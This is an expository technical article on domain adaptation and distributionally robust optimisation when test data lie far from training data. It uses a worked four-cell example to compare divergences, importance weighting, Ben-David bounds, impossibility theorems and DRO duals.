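# Domain adaptation and distributionally robust optimisation under large distribution shift

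## Background: distant test distributions and what a guarantee says

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a diagnostic model may be trained on scans from three hospitals and used at a fourth. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss on the training data, on the assumption that later inputs come from the same distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give two common reasons why this assumption fails: biased selection of the training sample and an environment that changes over time.

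Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the assumption with a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, which is chosen by whoever trains the model. The aim is to find the model with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Domain adaptation more often uses some knowledge of the new data, typically a batch of unlabelled examples. Both are hardest when the new data lie far from all the training data and someone still needs a figure for the error there.

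AI safety researchers took up the problem because a model usually gives no sign that its inputs differ from its training data. These silent failures motivated an early grant proposal by Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*. Liang planned to use minimax optimisation (minimising the worst case) to train models for every target in a "safe" family, with run-time tests that would trigger a fallback when the assumptions failed.

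### Source, target and risk

The source distribution is the one that produced the labelled training data, such as scans from one hospital. There may be several sources. The target distribution is the one that produces the data the model is used on, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Risk is the expected loss under a stated distribution. With 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, so a model that gets 5% of target inputs wrong has a target risk of 0.05.

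For example, suppose every input falls into one of four cells, A, B, C and D, and all inputs in a cell are alike. The source never produces an input in D, so nobody knows how often the model errs there.

| Cell | Model's error rate | Source | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
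| Overall error | | 0.051 | 0.113 | 0.065 to 0.765 |

The source error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.051. The near target contains the same cells in different proportions, which raise the error to 0.113, more than double the source error. On the far target, cells B and C contribute 0.065. Cell D has a weight of 0.7 and an unknown error rate, so it contributes between 0 and 0.7. More data from the same source would not narrow this range.

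The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with positive probability. The source support here is A, B and C. Continuous inputs need a more careful definition, because each point has probability zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.

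The density ratio, or importance weight, at a point is the target probability divided by the source probability. For the near target it is 0.5 in A, about 1.33 in B and 3 in C. Multiplying each term in the sum for the source error, 0.051, by its ratio gives the near target's error, 0.113, so knowing the ratios is enough to compute that error from labelled source data. The far target's ratio in D is undefined because it would be 0.7 divided by zero.

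### What changes between source and target

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes while the label distribution given the input stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast differ but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Under label shift, the class proportions change while the input distribution within each class stays fixed, as when influenza goes from 5% of a clinic's patients to 30% but its symptoms stay the same. Under concept shift, the label distribution given the input changes, as when a bank tightens its lending rules and refuses an application it would have approved a year earlier.

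These categories overlap. When influenza becomes more common, the same cough is more likely to be influenza, so a label shift generally also changes the label distribution given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses "concept shift" only for cases in which the input distribution stays the same, but the wider usage allows the input distribution to change too. The wider usage fits distant targets better because their inputs have nearly always changed.

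According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are intuitive and partly because they keep the computation manageable. The paper also reports the criticism that neither is enough alone for common adaptation tasks. It studies a combined form, factorizable joint shift, which arises when a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other. For example, moving to a new hospital might well involve both shifts, because the patients are sicker and the scanner is different.

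Both target figures in the four-cell example depend on the error rates in A, B and C carrying over, as they do under covariate shift. If the correct labels in A also changed, the model's error there could rise from 0.01 to as much as 1, which would raise the near target's overall error from 0.113 to 0.41.

The distinction cannot be drawn in cell D, because concept shift compares the source's labels for an input with the target's labels for the same input, and the source has no labels in D. Chen and Xia prove the general result that if the target reaches outside the source support, the average of a source conditional probability over the target is arbitrary, because a distribution determines its conditional probabilities only where it has mass. If the source and target labels agree exactly on B and C, the concept shift measured under the far target can be any number from 0 to 0.7, depending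 on which labels one attributes to the source in D. No amount of source data can rule out any of these choices.

### What each distance counts as far

"Far" only has meaning relative to a chosen distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it is at most 1. The source and the near target differ most on event A, which has probability 0.6 under the source and 0.3 under the target, so their distance is 0.3. The source and the far target differ most on the event "C or D", which has probability 0.1 under the source and 0.9 under the target, so their distance is 0.8.

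An f-divergence works from the density ratio. It takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0, applies it to the ratio at each point, and averages the results under the source:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

Here P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution. f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Both are infinite if the target gives positive probability to any event that has zero probability under the source.

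Unlike the other two, the Wasserstein distance requires a distance between individual inputs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, explains it with two piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. This is the first-order version, the most common one below. If the four cells lie on a line, one unit apart, reaching the near target means moving 0.3 of the mass from A to B and 0.2 from B to C, which gives a distance of 0.5.

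| Distance from the source | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | infinite |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.58 | infinite |
| Wasserstein, cells one unit apart | 0.5 | 2.1 |

A ball around the source is the set of all distributions within some radius of it, so its contents depend on the distance used. A KL or chi-square ball contains only reweightings of the source. These can make C three times as common, but D keeps zero probability at any finite radius. Total variation is also an f-divergence, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, but this f grows slowly enough that the divergence stays finite when mass lies outside the source support. An unrestricted total variation ball of radius 0.3 therefore includes distributions that put 0.3 of their mass in D. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that most of the literature excludes these distributions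 by adding a condition that limits the ball to the source support. Hu and colleagues build the same condition into their definition for every f-divergence.

In practice the ball is usually centred on the training sample, because the source distribution is unknown, and this creates a further problem for f-divergences. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to each training point. As *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out, every continuous distribution, including a continuous source, is therefore at the same maximal divergence from the sample, and the ball contains none of them until its radius is large enough to include every distribution. By contrast, as the sample grows, it converges to its source under the Wasserstein distance.

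A Wasserstein ball also allows points to move. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) states that a ball of any positive radius includes, for every input at a finite distance, a distribution that gives that input some probability. With the cells on a line and D one unit beyond C, a radius of 0.03 is enough to move 0.03 of the mass from C to D. The drawback is that the ball's contents depend on the distance between inputs. If D lay only 0.1 beyond C, the far target would be 1.47 from the source instead of 2.1, even with the same probabilities. A suitable distance is hard to choose for images, because a street by day and the same street by night are far apart pixel by pixel, yet a person would label both the same way.

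### Four kinds of guarantee

If the target belongs to DRO's uncertainty set, its risk is no higher than the highest risk in the set. One such set contains all input distributions on A, B and C within total variation 0.3 of the source. With the error rates within cells held fixed, the worst distribution in this set moves 0.3 of the mass from A to C and has an error of 0.138. The near target belongs to the set, and its error of 0.113 is below that bound. If the set also allows mass on D, the worst-case error rises to 0.348, because the same 0.3 of the mass can move to D, where the model might always be wrong. The far target, at distance 0.8, is outside both sets, so neither bound applies to it.

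A bound that grows with distance has no such edge. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study a model's excess loss on the target, meaning the amount by which it falls short of the best model there. For ERM their bound is

$$\text{excess loss on the target}\;\le\; L\cdot W(\text{source},\text{target})+C$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance and C collects sampling error and the gap between the best losses achievable on source and target. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the loss can change from one input to another. They also give an example in which the excess loss really does grow linearly with the shift, so no cleverer proof would remove that dependence for ERM. For DRO over a Wasserstein ball they replace the distance from the source with the distance from the nearest member of the ball, and add a penalty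 that grows with the radius.

Choosing a Lipschitz constant means assuming something about the error in the unknown cell, D. In the four-cell example the error rate rises by 0.25 between B and C, so the limit per unit of distance must be at least 0.25. If it is exactly 0.25, target error is at most source error plus 0.25 times the Wasserstein distance. This gives 0.176 for the near target and 0.576 for the far one. Even 0.576 is better than the 0.765 that the table allows, but the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the error in D is at most 0.55, one step up from C. No labelled example from D supports this assumption.

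A model can also abstain on inputs where it has too little information, in which case the guarantee covers only the inputs it answers. Kumar describes a 2016 paper by Khani and others in which a system that translates questions into logical queries either answers correctly or abstains, with 100% precision under the paper's modelling assumptions. Precision means little without the share of inputs answered, because a system can avoid all errors by never answering. If the model in the example refuses everything in D, it answers 30% of the far target and gets about 22% of those answers wrong. If it also refuses C, it answers only 10% of the far target, and the error falls to 5%.

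Refusal can apply to a whole target instead of single inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a scheme in which the learner takes labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, runs a test, and either issues a model with an error bound or rejects the target. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, carried the scheme over from classification to regression with neural networks. Their definition has two clauses:

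- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts, the target loss is at most opt + λ + ε. Here opt is the lowest source loss that any function in the chosen class achieves, λ is the lowest sum of source and target loss that a single function in the class achieves, and ε is a tolerance.
- **Completeness.** If source and target inputs have the same distribution, the procedure accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

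This approach is attractive because soundness requires no assumption about the target inputs, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues need a mild limit on the size of the target labels. Their test compares the covariance matrices of certain features on the two samples. When the matrices match closely, functions built from those features that have low error on the source also have low error on the target, even if the input distribution has changed.

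Two weaknesses remain. First, λ depends on target labels, which the procedure never sees, so an accepted target can still have a high error if no single function does well on both distributions. In classification the multiplier on λ can be large. One bound in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* is 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100% error, and so guarantees nothing, once λ is above about 3%. Second, completeness requires acceptance only when the inputs have not shifted at all, so a procedure that rejected even the near target would still meet the definition. Any procedure that meets the definition would have to reject the far target almost every time if the four cells are unrelated categories and the class contains every way of labelling them, because the data would look the same whether the model was right or wrong in D.

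## Checking what the available data can support

In the four-cell example, labelled source data are enough to determine the model's error on the near target but not on the far one. Real problems rarely include such a table, so anyone who needs a guarantee must first find out which case applies.

The first step is to establish which data exist. Labelled examples from one source are the minimum. Labels from several sources, such as different hospitals, also show how much the labels for similar inputs vary between sources. Unlabelled target inputs show how inputs are distributed in the target domain. Target labels, even a few, are the only data that give direct evidence of target error.

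The next check is how far the source and target supports overlap. One way to measure this is to train a classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs to tell them apart. Its odds for "target" estimate the density ratio. For the near target, a good classifier would give odds of 3 to 1 in cell C. For the far target, it would assign every input in D to the target. However, a finite sample leaves some doubt about whether the source ever produces inputs in D. If it produced them with probability 0.001, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none 37% of the time.

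Finally, someone has to choose whether to assume covariate shift or label shift, which differ in the part of the distribution that stays fixed. This choice cannot be made from unlabelled data alone and requires knowledge of how the data arise. For example, a new scanner changes the images but not the diseases, whereas an epidemic changes the class proportions.

### Importance weighting and effective sample size

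If covariate shift holds and the source support contains the target support, labelled source data can stand in for labelled target data. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, write the target risk of a model h as a weighted average over the source:

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(x)\,L(h(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

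Here L is the loss, and S and T stand for source and target. The identity follows from multiplying and dividing each term of the target average by the source probability, which must be positive wherever the target probability is. Under covariate shift, source labels can then replace target labels. The same identity turned the source error of 0.051 into the near target's 0.113. Importance weighting trains a model by minimising this weighted average over the source sample.

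The price is extra variance, because a few examples with large weights can dominate the average. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that for bounded losses the average squared ratio controls this variance. The effective sample size divides the number of labelled source examples, n, by the same quantity:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]}$$

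For the near target, the average squared ratio is 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 1.33² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.583, so 1,000 labelled source examples give an effective sample size of about 632. If the target lay entirely in C, the ratio there would be 10 and the average squared ratio would also be 10. The effective sample size would then be 100, the expected number of source examples in C.

The formula is a rule of thumb, because it ignores where the model makes its mistakes. In the example, mistakes are most common in C, which also has the largest weight. The weighted estimate of the near target's error therefore has a standard error of 0.017 with 1,000 source labels. About 350 target labels would give the same standard error.

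That figure applies to one model, fixed in advance and checked on held-out source data. A guarantee for whichever model training selects is more expensive. Maia Polo and Vicente adapt a bound that Cortes and colleagues proved, under which target risk exceeds the weighted training loss by at most

$$2^{5/4}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}}\left(\frac{p\log(2en/p)+\log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

for every model in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and p measures how complex the class is. With p = 10, δ = 0.05 and the near target's ratios, the allowance is 1.09 for 1,000 examples, so the bound is vacuous. For 100,000 examples it falls to 0.24.

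Inputs with many features reduce the effective sample size further. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises it in the large-sample limit. If an input consisted of ten independent features, each distributed like the four cells under the source and the near target, the average squared ratio would be 1.583 to the tenth power, or about 99. A sample of 1,000 would then have an effective size of about 10. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting features or reducing dimensions before weighting. This is safe only if covariate shift still holds for the remaining features. That assumption can fail when a discarded feature affects the label and has itself shifted.

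Another remedy is to cap the large weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Capping the weight in C at 2 would lower the estimate for the near target from 0.113 to 0.083, making the model look safer than it is.

For the far target, the ratio is infinite on D, where there are no source examples to weight. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, can miss this because it is computed only from the weights of the source examples, as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 source examples, the far target's ratios of 0, 0.33 and 2 in A, B and C give an effective sample size of about 208, which seems adequate. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.3, the share of the target that the source covers. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this warning.

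A little overlap would not help much. If D had a probability of 0.001 in the source, the average squared ratio would be about 490, and 1,000 source labels would be about as informative as two target labels.

### Why source data cannot determine labels outside their support

A short proof shows that no better method would solve the far target. Suppose the possible labels are 0 and 1, and consider two versions of the target. Both have the far target's input distribution and the source's label distribution in B and C. Every input in D has the label 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

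The labelled source data have the same distribution in both versions, and so do the unlabelled target inputs. Any training procedure therefore produces the same model, or the same distribution over models if it uses randomness. Whatever that model predicts for an input in D is wrong in exactly one of the two versions. Its error rates on D in the two versions therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Since D has weight 0.7, it contributes at least 0.35 to target error in the worse version. Adding the 0.065 from B and C gives a target error of at least 0.415.

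The argument holds for any amount of data, and both versions of the target satisfy covariate shift. In general, if a share τ of the target lies outside the source support, no method can guarantee an error below τ/2 with two classes. With ten equally possible classes, this lower bound rises to 0.9τ.

Learned features do not avoid the problem. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if a representation of the inputs chosen from source data alone gives better predictions than a constant on some suitable target, it does worse than a constant on infinitely many other targets. The proof uses the same freedom to choose labels outside the source.

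### The Ben-David bound

Importance weighting needs the density ratio. The best-known alternative compares source and target only through the models under consideration. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state for 0-1 loss and two classes. Leaving out the sampling error, it is

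$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the model's source error. The second is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error of any single model, as in the soundness clause for testable learning.

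For the proof, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the frequency with which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that frequency is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½d. When h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

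Unlike total variation distance, the discrepancy d can be estimated from finite unlabelled samples when the model class is simple enough. The estimate depends on how well a classifier can tell source samples from target samples, and the classifier must come from a family defined by where pairs of models in the class disagree. Redko and colleagues give an example in which a nonlinear classifier can separate the samples but a linear one cannot. A richer class can therefore give a larger discrepancy for the same data.

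The bound's generality makes it loose. Suppose the labels in the four-cell example are binary and the class contains every way of labelling the cells. The discrepancy term is then the total variation distance, which is 0.3 for the near target. The model is the best shared classifier, because the opposite label in any of A, B or C would be wrong more often. λ is therefore 0.051 + 0.113 = 0.164. The bound is 0.051 + 0.3 + 0.164 = 0.515, while the true error is 0.113. For the far target, the bound is at least 0.967, which is looser than the 0.765 that follows from assuming the model always fails in D.

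A related bound covers other losses, including those for regression. It uses the discrepancy distance, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced in *Domain Adaptation*. According to Redko and colleagues, this bound can be tighter when the same model is best on both domains. On the near target it gives 0.413 instead of 0.515, but 0.113 of that is the best model's target error, which is the figure the user wanted. The λ term has the same problem. Both bounds explain when adaptation can work, but neither can be computed without some knowledge of target labels.

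### Why every term is necessary

The source error term is necessary because target error equals source error when the two domains are identical. For the other two terms, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives constructions in which covariate shift holds and one of the terms is small, yet every learning method can fail. For any learning method and any finite numbers of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, there is a target on which the method's error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

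An example with 2,000 points on a line, alternating between target and source, shows why a small discrepancy is not enough. All the source points have the label 0. The models are thresholds, which give one label to the left of a cut-off and the other to the right, so two thresholds disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost the same share of source points as of target points, so the discrepancy term is only 0.001. But the target labels might be all 0 or all 1. The available data are the same in both cases, and any model's errors on the two possible targets add up to 1. If the target labels are all 1, no threshold does well on both domains, and λ is 0.999.

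A small λ is not enough either. In one example, 99% of the source is spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, and the remaining 1% is on points between 0.99 and 1. The source label is 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 elsewhere. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, on points that alternate with the source's, so the discrepancy term is 0.99. If the target labels are all 1, the threshold that always predicts 1 makes no target errors and gets 2% of the source wrong. If they are all 0, the threshold that predicts 0 only above 0.97 makes no target errors and gets 1% of the source wrong. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases, but the learner cannot distinguish them.

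In both constructions, as in cell D, no target point is ever a source point. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the learner would still fail if the target points had a tiny source probability. They add that in a very large domain the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples, so assuming covariate shift alone provides little information about the target. Photographs are an example, since no two are identical pixel by pixel. The learner also needs an assumption that similar inputs have similar labels.

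Without the alternation, adaptation can succeed despite a large discrepancy. Let the source be uniform between 0 and 1 with the same labels, and the target uniform between 0.99 and 1. Ordinary training picks the threshold at 0.97, which misclassifies the whole target if covariate shift holds. Importance weighting finds the right threshold with enough data, although 1,000 source labels give an effective sample size of only 10. If the target labels are all 0 instead, covariate shift fails, ordinary training makes no target errors, and weighting gets every target label wrong. The source labels and target inputs are the same in both cases, so this data cannot distinguish them.

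The λ term matters for a popular family of methods that learn features under which source and target look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that the objective of many such methods can be minimal while the target error is arbitrarily bad. In the four-cell example, a feature map that treats D as A reduces the far target's distance from the source from 0.8 to 0.2. Source error stays at 0.051, so the visible terms add up to 0.251. But if the labels in D are the opposite of those the model gives in A, the target error is 0.765, and the difference is entirely in the unobserved λ.

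### When target error is identifiable

Estimating the error of an existing model is in general no easier than training a good one. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider the case where the full source distribution and the target input distribution are known exactly. They prove that these distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, determine the target error of every classifier if and only if they determine the target label distribution given the input.

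The label distribution determines the error of any classifier. Conversely, data that determine the error of every classifier also determine the label distribution. To see why, suppose that two different label distributions fit everything known. With binary labels, label 1 is more common under one than under the other in some region of inputs. Take two classifiers that differ only in that region, where one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. The gap between their errors depends on how common label 1 is there, so at least one of them has a different error under the two distributions.

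Assuming covariate shift with overlapping supports determines the target label distribution. Assuming label shift also determines it under suitable conditions, using weights that depend on the class instead of the input. However, the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping normal distributions, but a clinic is a simpler example. Suppose influenza affects 5% of source patients, and 90% of patients with influenza cough, compared with 20% of the others. Then 23.5% of source patients cough. Suppose 41% of target patients do.

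| Rule | Source error | Target error under covariate shift | Target error under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose influenza if the patient coughs | 0.195 | 0.335 | 0.170 |
| Never diagnose influenza | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.300 |

Under covariate shift, a patient with a cough is as likely to have influenza as before, so most of the extra coughing has some other cause. Under label shift, the extra coughing comes from an influenza rate of 30%. The choice of assumption changes both the error estimates and which rule is better. Data from more patients without diagnoses would not show which assumption holds, because it would only make the estimate that 41% of patients cough more precise.

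Garg and colleagues' result applies to methods that must work for every classifier. Practical error estimators can do better on particular models, but only under some assumption about the model or the shift.

### What extra information buys

A learner can use unlabelled target inputs to find out which parts of the source matter. Redko and colleagues give an example with three points on a line, where the outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. A single threshold can classify the middle point and only one of the outer points correctly. The target contains the middle point and one outer point in equal proportions. A learner that sees a few unlabelled target inputs can tell which outer point matters. Without them, it may pick the wrong one and have a target error of one half, even with unlimited source labels.

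Those inputs can also show how much of a target lies outside the source support, where a model would have to abstain to keep its guarantee.

Learning the density ratio may take a great many inputs. Ben-David and Urner prove this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* for a seemingly easy problem, in which covariate shift holds, the ratio never exceeds 2, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. If the ratio were known, the effective sample size would be at least n/2 and a few source labels would be enough. When it is unknown, the source and target samples together must grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs, according to Redko and colleagues' statement of the result. For a trillion possible inputs, with error and failure probability both at 0.1, about 775,000 examples are needed. Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the sample can consist of unlabelled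 target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

A second source can fill a gap in support. Suppose half the labelled data came from a hospital whose inputs fall in B, C and D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The pooled data would give D a probability of 0.25, and the far target's average squared ratio would be about 2.22. If labels depend on inputs in the same way at both hospitals and in the target, 1,000 pooled examples would be worth about 449. Comparing the hospitals' labels in B and C tests part of that assumption, but agreement between the hospitals does not prove that the target agrees too.

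Target labels are the most useful data to have. A single target label would solve Ben-David and Urner's problem, because it would show whether the labels are all 0 or all 1. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues show how to weight source error against target error in training, given the discrepancy between the domains, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the hypothesis class. The resulting bound is always at least as tight as one that uses target labels alone or gives both errors equal weight.

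Target labels can also be used to check a finished model. With 100 labels drawn at random from the target and kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives 95% confidence that target error is at most 0.12 above the observed rate. This requires no assumption about the shift. If the error rates in B and C are the same in the target as in the source, it is better to draw all 100 labels from D. The 0.12 margin then applies only to D, which makes up 70% of the target, so the margin on overall error falls to about 0.09.

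## Robust optimisation over a ball around the training distribution

When nobody has any target data at training time, labelled or unlabelled, DRO can still give a guarantee for every target within a stated distance of the source. The procedure is to choose a distance, choose a radius, train the model with the smallest worst-case risk in the resulting ball, and read off that worst-case risk as the guarantee. In symbols, training solves

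$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z for an input with its label, ℓ for the loss, P for the source, D for the distance and r for the radius.

The inner problem ranges over infinitely many distributions. In practice one solves it through its dual, an equivalent minimisation over one or two numbers.

### The capped density ratio

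The simplest set contains every distribution whose density ratio to the source is at most some cap c. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that the worst-case risk over this set is the average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least 1/c of the source. In finance the same quantity has the name conditional value at risk. Its dual has a single variable, η:

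$$\sup_{Q/P\,\le\,c}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+c\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

The subscript + turns negative values into zero. Any η gives a valid upper bound because the average loss under Q is at most η plus the average amount by which the loss exceeds η, and that average excess is at most c times as large under Q as under the source. The best η acts as a threshold, and losses below it do not affect the bound.

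In the four-cell example, a cap of 3 is the smallest that includes the near target, whose ratio in C is 3. If only the proportions of the cells can change, the best threshold is 0.05, the error rate in B. The dual then gives a bound of 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125. The worst distribution has 0.3 of its mass in C and 0.7 in B. The near target's error is 0.113, which is below the bound.

The worst case is higher if the weights can differ between individual examples in the same cell. The loss on a single prediction is 0 or 1, the best threshold is 0, and the dual gives 3 × 0.051 = 0.153. A distribution reaches that figure only if it triples the weight of every misclassified example. If it shrinks the weight of all correct ones equally, the error rate within C rises from 0.30 to about 0.59. All inputs in C are alike, so their error rate can rise only if their labels change. A ball over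 inputs and labels together therefore includes concept shift as well as covariate shift.

### Duals for f-divergence and Wasserstein balls

For a general f-divergence the dual has two variables:

$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda r+\eta\Big\}$$

Here f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. The variable λ is a price on distance from the source, and η keeps the total probability at 1. For the chi-square divergence the solution is simple as long as the radius is small enough that no example's weight falls to zero:

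$$\text{worst-case risk}=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

The near target's chi-square divergence from the source is 0.58. Across the cells, the error rate has mean 0.051 and variance 0.0072, so the worst-case error rate over a chi-square ball of that radius is 0.116. DRO over this ball thus trades a somewhat higher average loss for a lower variance.

Training alternates between finding the worst-case weights on the training examples for the current model and updating the model on the weighted loss. Duchi and Namkoong find the weights with a fast bisection search and apply the method to datasets of up to about 100,000 examples.

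A Wasserstein ball lets probability move to new places, so its dual contains a search over places:

$$\sup_{W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Each source point z moves to the point z′ that maximises the loss at z′ minus λ times the distance from z to z′. If the four cells lie on a line one unit apart and the model is always wrong in D, the best λ for a radius of 0.5 is 0.475. In the worst distribution, all the probability in C and two-thirds of that in B moves to D, which raises the error to 0.311.

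This search is harder than finding weights. Duchi and Namkoong point out that tractable versions exist only under restrictive conditions. For neural networks, a common substitute from Sinha and colleagues (2017) fixes a penalty on distance instead of a radius. It moves each training point by gradient ascent on its loss minus the penalty, then updates the model on the moved points. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this is a special case of a wider family of methods. Some of these add random noise to the moves, so that one training point produces a spread of bad cases. Xu and Zhu also show that a poorly chosen penalty can produce unrealistic samples, and suggest using samples from an earlier stage of the process. Gradient ascent on a neural network may stop before it reaches the worst point, and the resulting figure is then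 below the true worst case, so the method doesn't provide a guarantee.

The next table gives the smallest ball of each kind that contains each target, and the model's worst-case error within that ball. Only the proportions of the cells can change, and every prediction in D counts as wrong.

| Ball | Radius to include near target | Worst-case error | Radius to include far target | Worst-case error |
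|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped ratio | 3 | 0.125 | none | – |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.123 | none | – |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.58 | 0.116 | none | – |
| Total variation, mass on D allowed | 0.3 | 0.348 | 0.8 | 0.835 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.311 | 2.1 | 0.868 |

The first three balls give tight bounds for the near target, whose error is 0.113, but they contain only reweightings of the source, so they exclude the far target at any radius. Their worst-case error rises with the radius until it levels off at 0.30, the error rate in C. The far target's error can be as high as 0.765, so this plateau is not a guarantee against every shift, though someone who increased the radius to be safe might mistake it for one.

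The other two balls do contain the far target, but their bounds are even higher than 0.765 because they also contain distributions with more mass in D.

### Choosing the radius

Source data alone cannot show how far the target distribution is from the source. In much of the theory, the radius instead allows for sampling error in the training set. For example, under the chi-square formula with n examples and a radius of 2.7/n, the worst-case risk on the sample equals the average loss plus 1.64 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound for source risk.

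Such a ball gives very little protection against shift. With 1,000 examples, it allows the share of C to rise from 0.1 to at most 0.116, and with 100,000 examples, to about 0.102. The share of C in the near target is 0.3. Collecting more source data shrinks the ball but doesn't bring the target any closer. Hu and colleagues, and also Duchi and Namkoong, distinguish this use from their own, in which the radius stays fixed as the sample grows.

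Wasserstein theory has developed similarly. According to Li and colleagues, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) proved finite-sample guarantees with a radius that shrinks like n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of samples and d > 2 is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Later work reached the faster rate of n to the power −1/2 for structured models such as linear ones. Because the radius goes to zero in both cases, Li and colleagues conclude that DRO is a tool against overfitting.

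For a fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong offer two rules of thumb:

- **Split the source by outcome.** Sort the training data by the value to be predicted, divide them into five equal groups, and hold out a fifth of each group. Then choose the divergence and radius whose model has the lowest loss on its worst held-out group.
- **Use a small extra sample from a difficult population.** Choose the divergence and radius that do best on it.

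They tested the second rule on simulated data with a continuous range of groups. The training set had 1,000 examples, the extra sample had 100 from a group in the middle of the range, and the test group was at the far end, where the training data had no examples. The chosen model did well on the test group and lost little on average. But the test group followed the same linear pattern as the others. They say the only formal guarantee is for targets inside the chosen ball, and they call the choice of ball the method's most important limitation.

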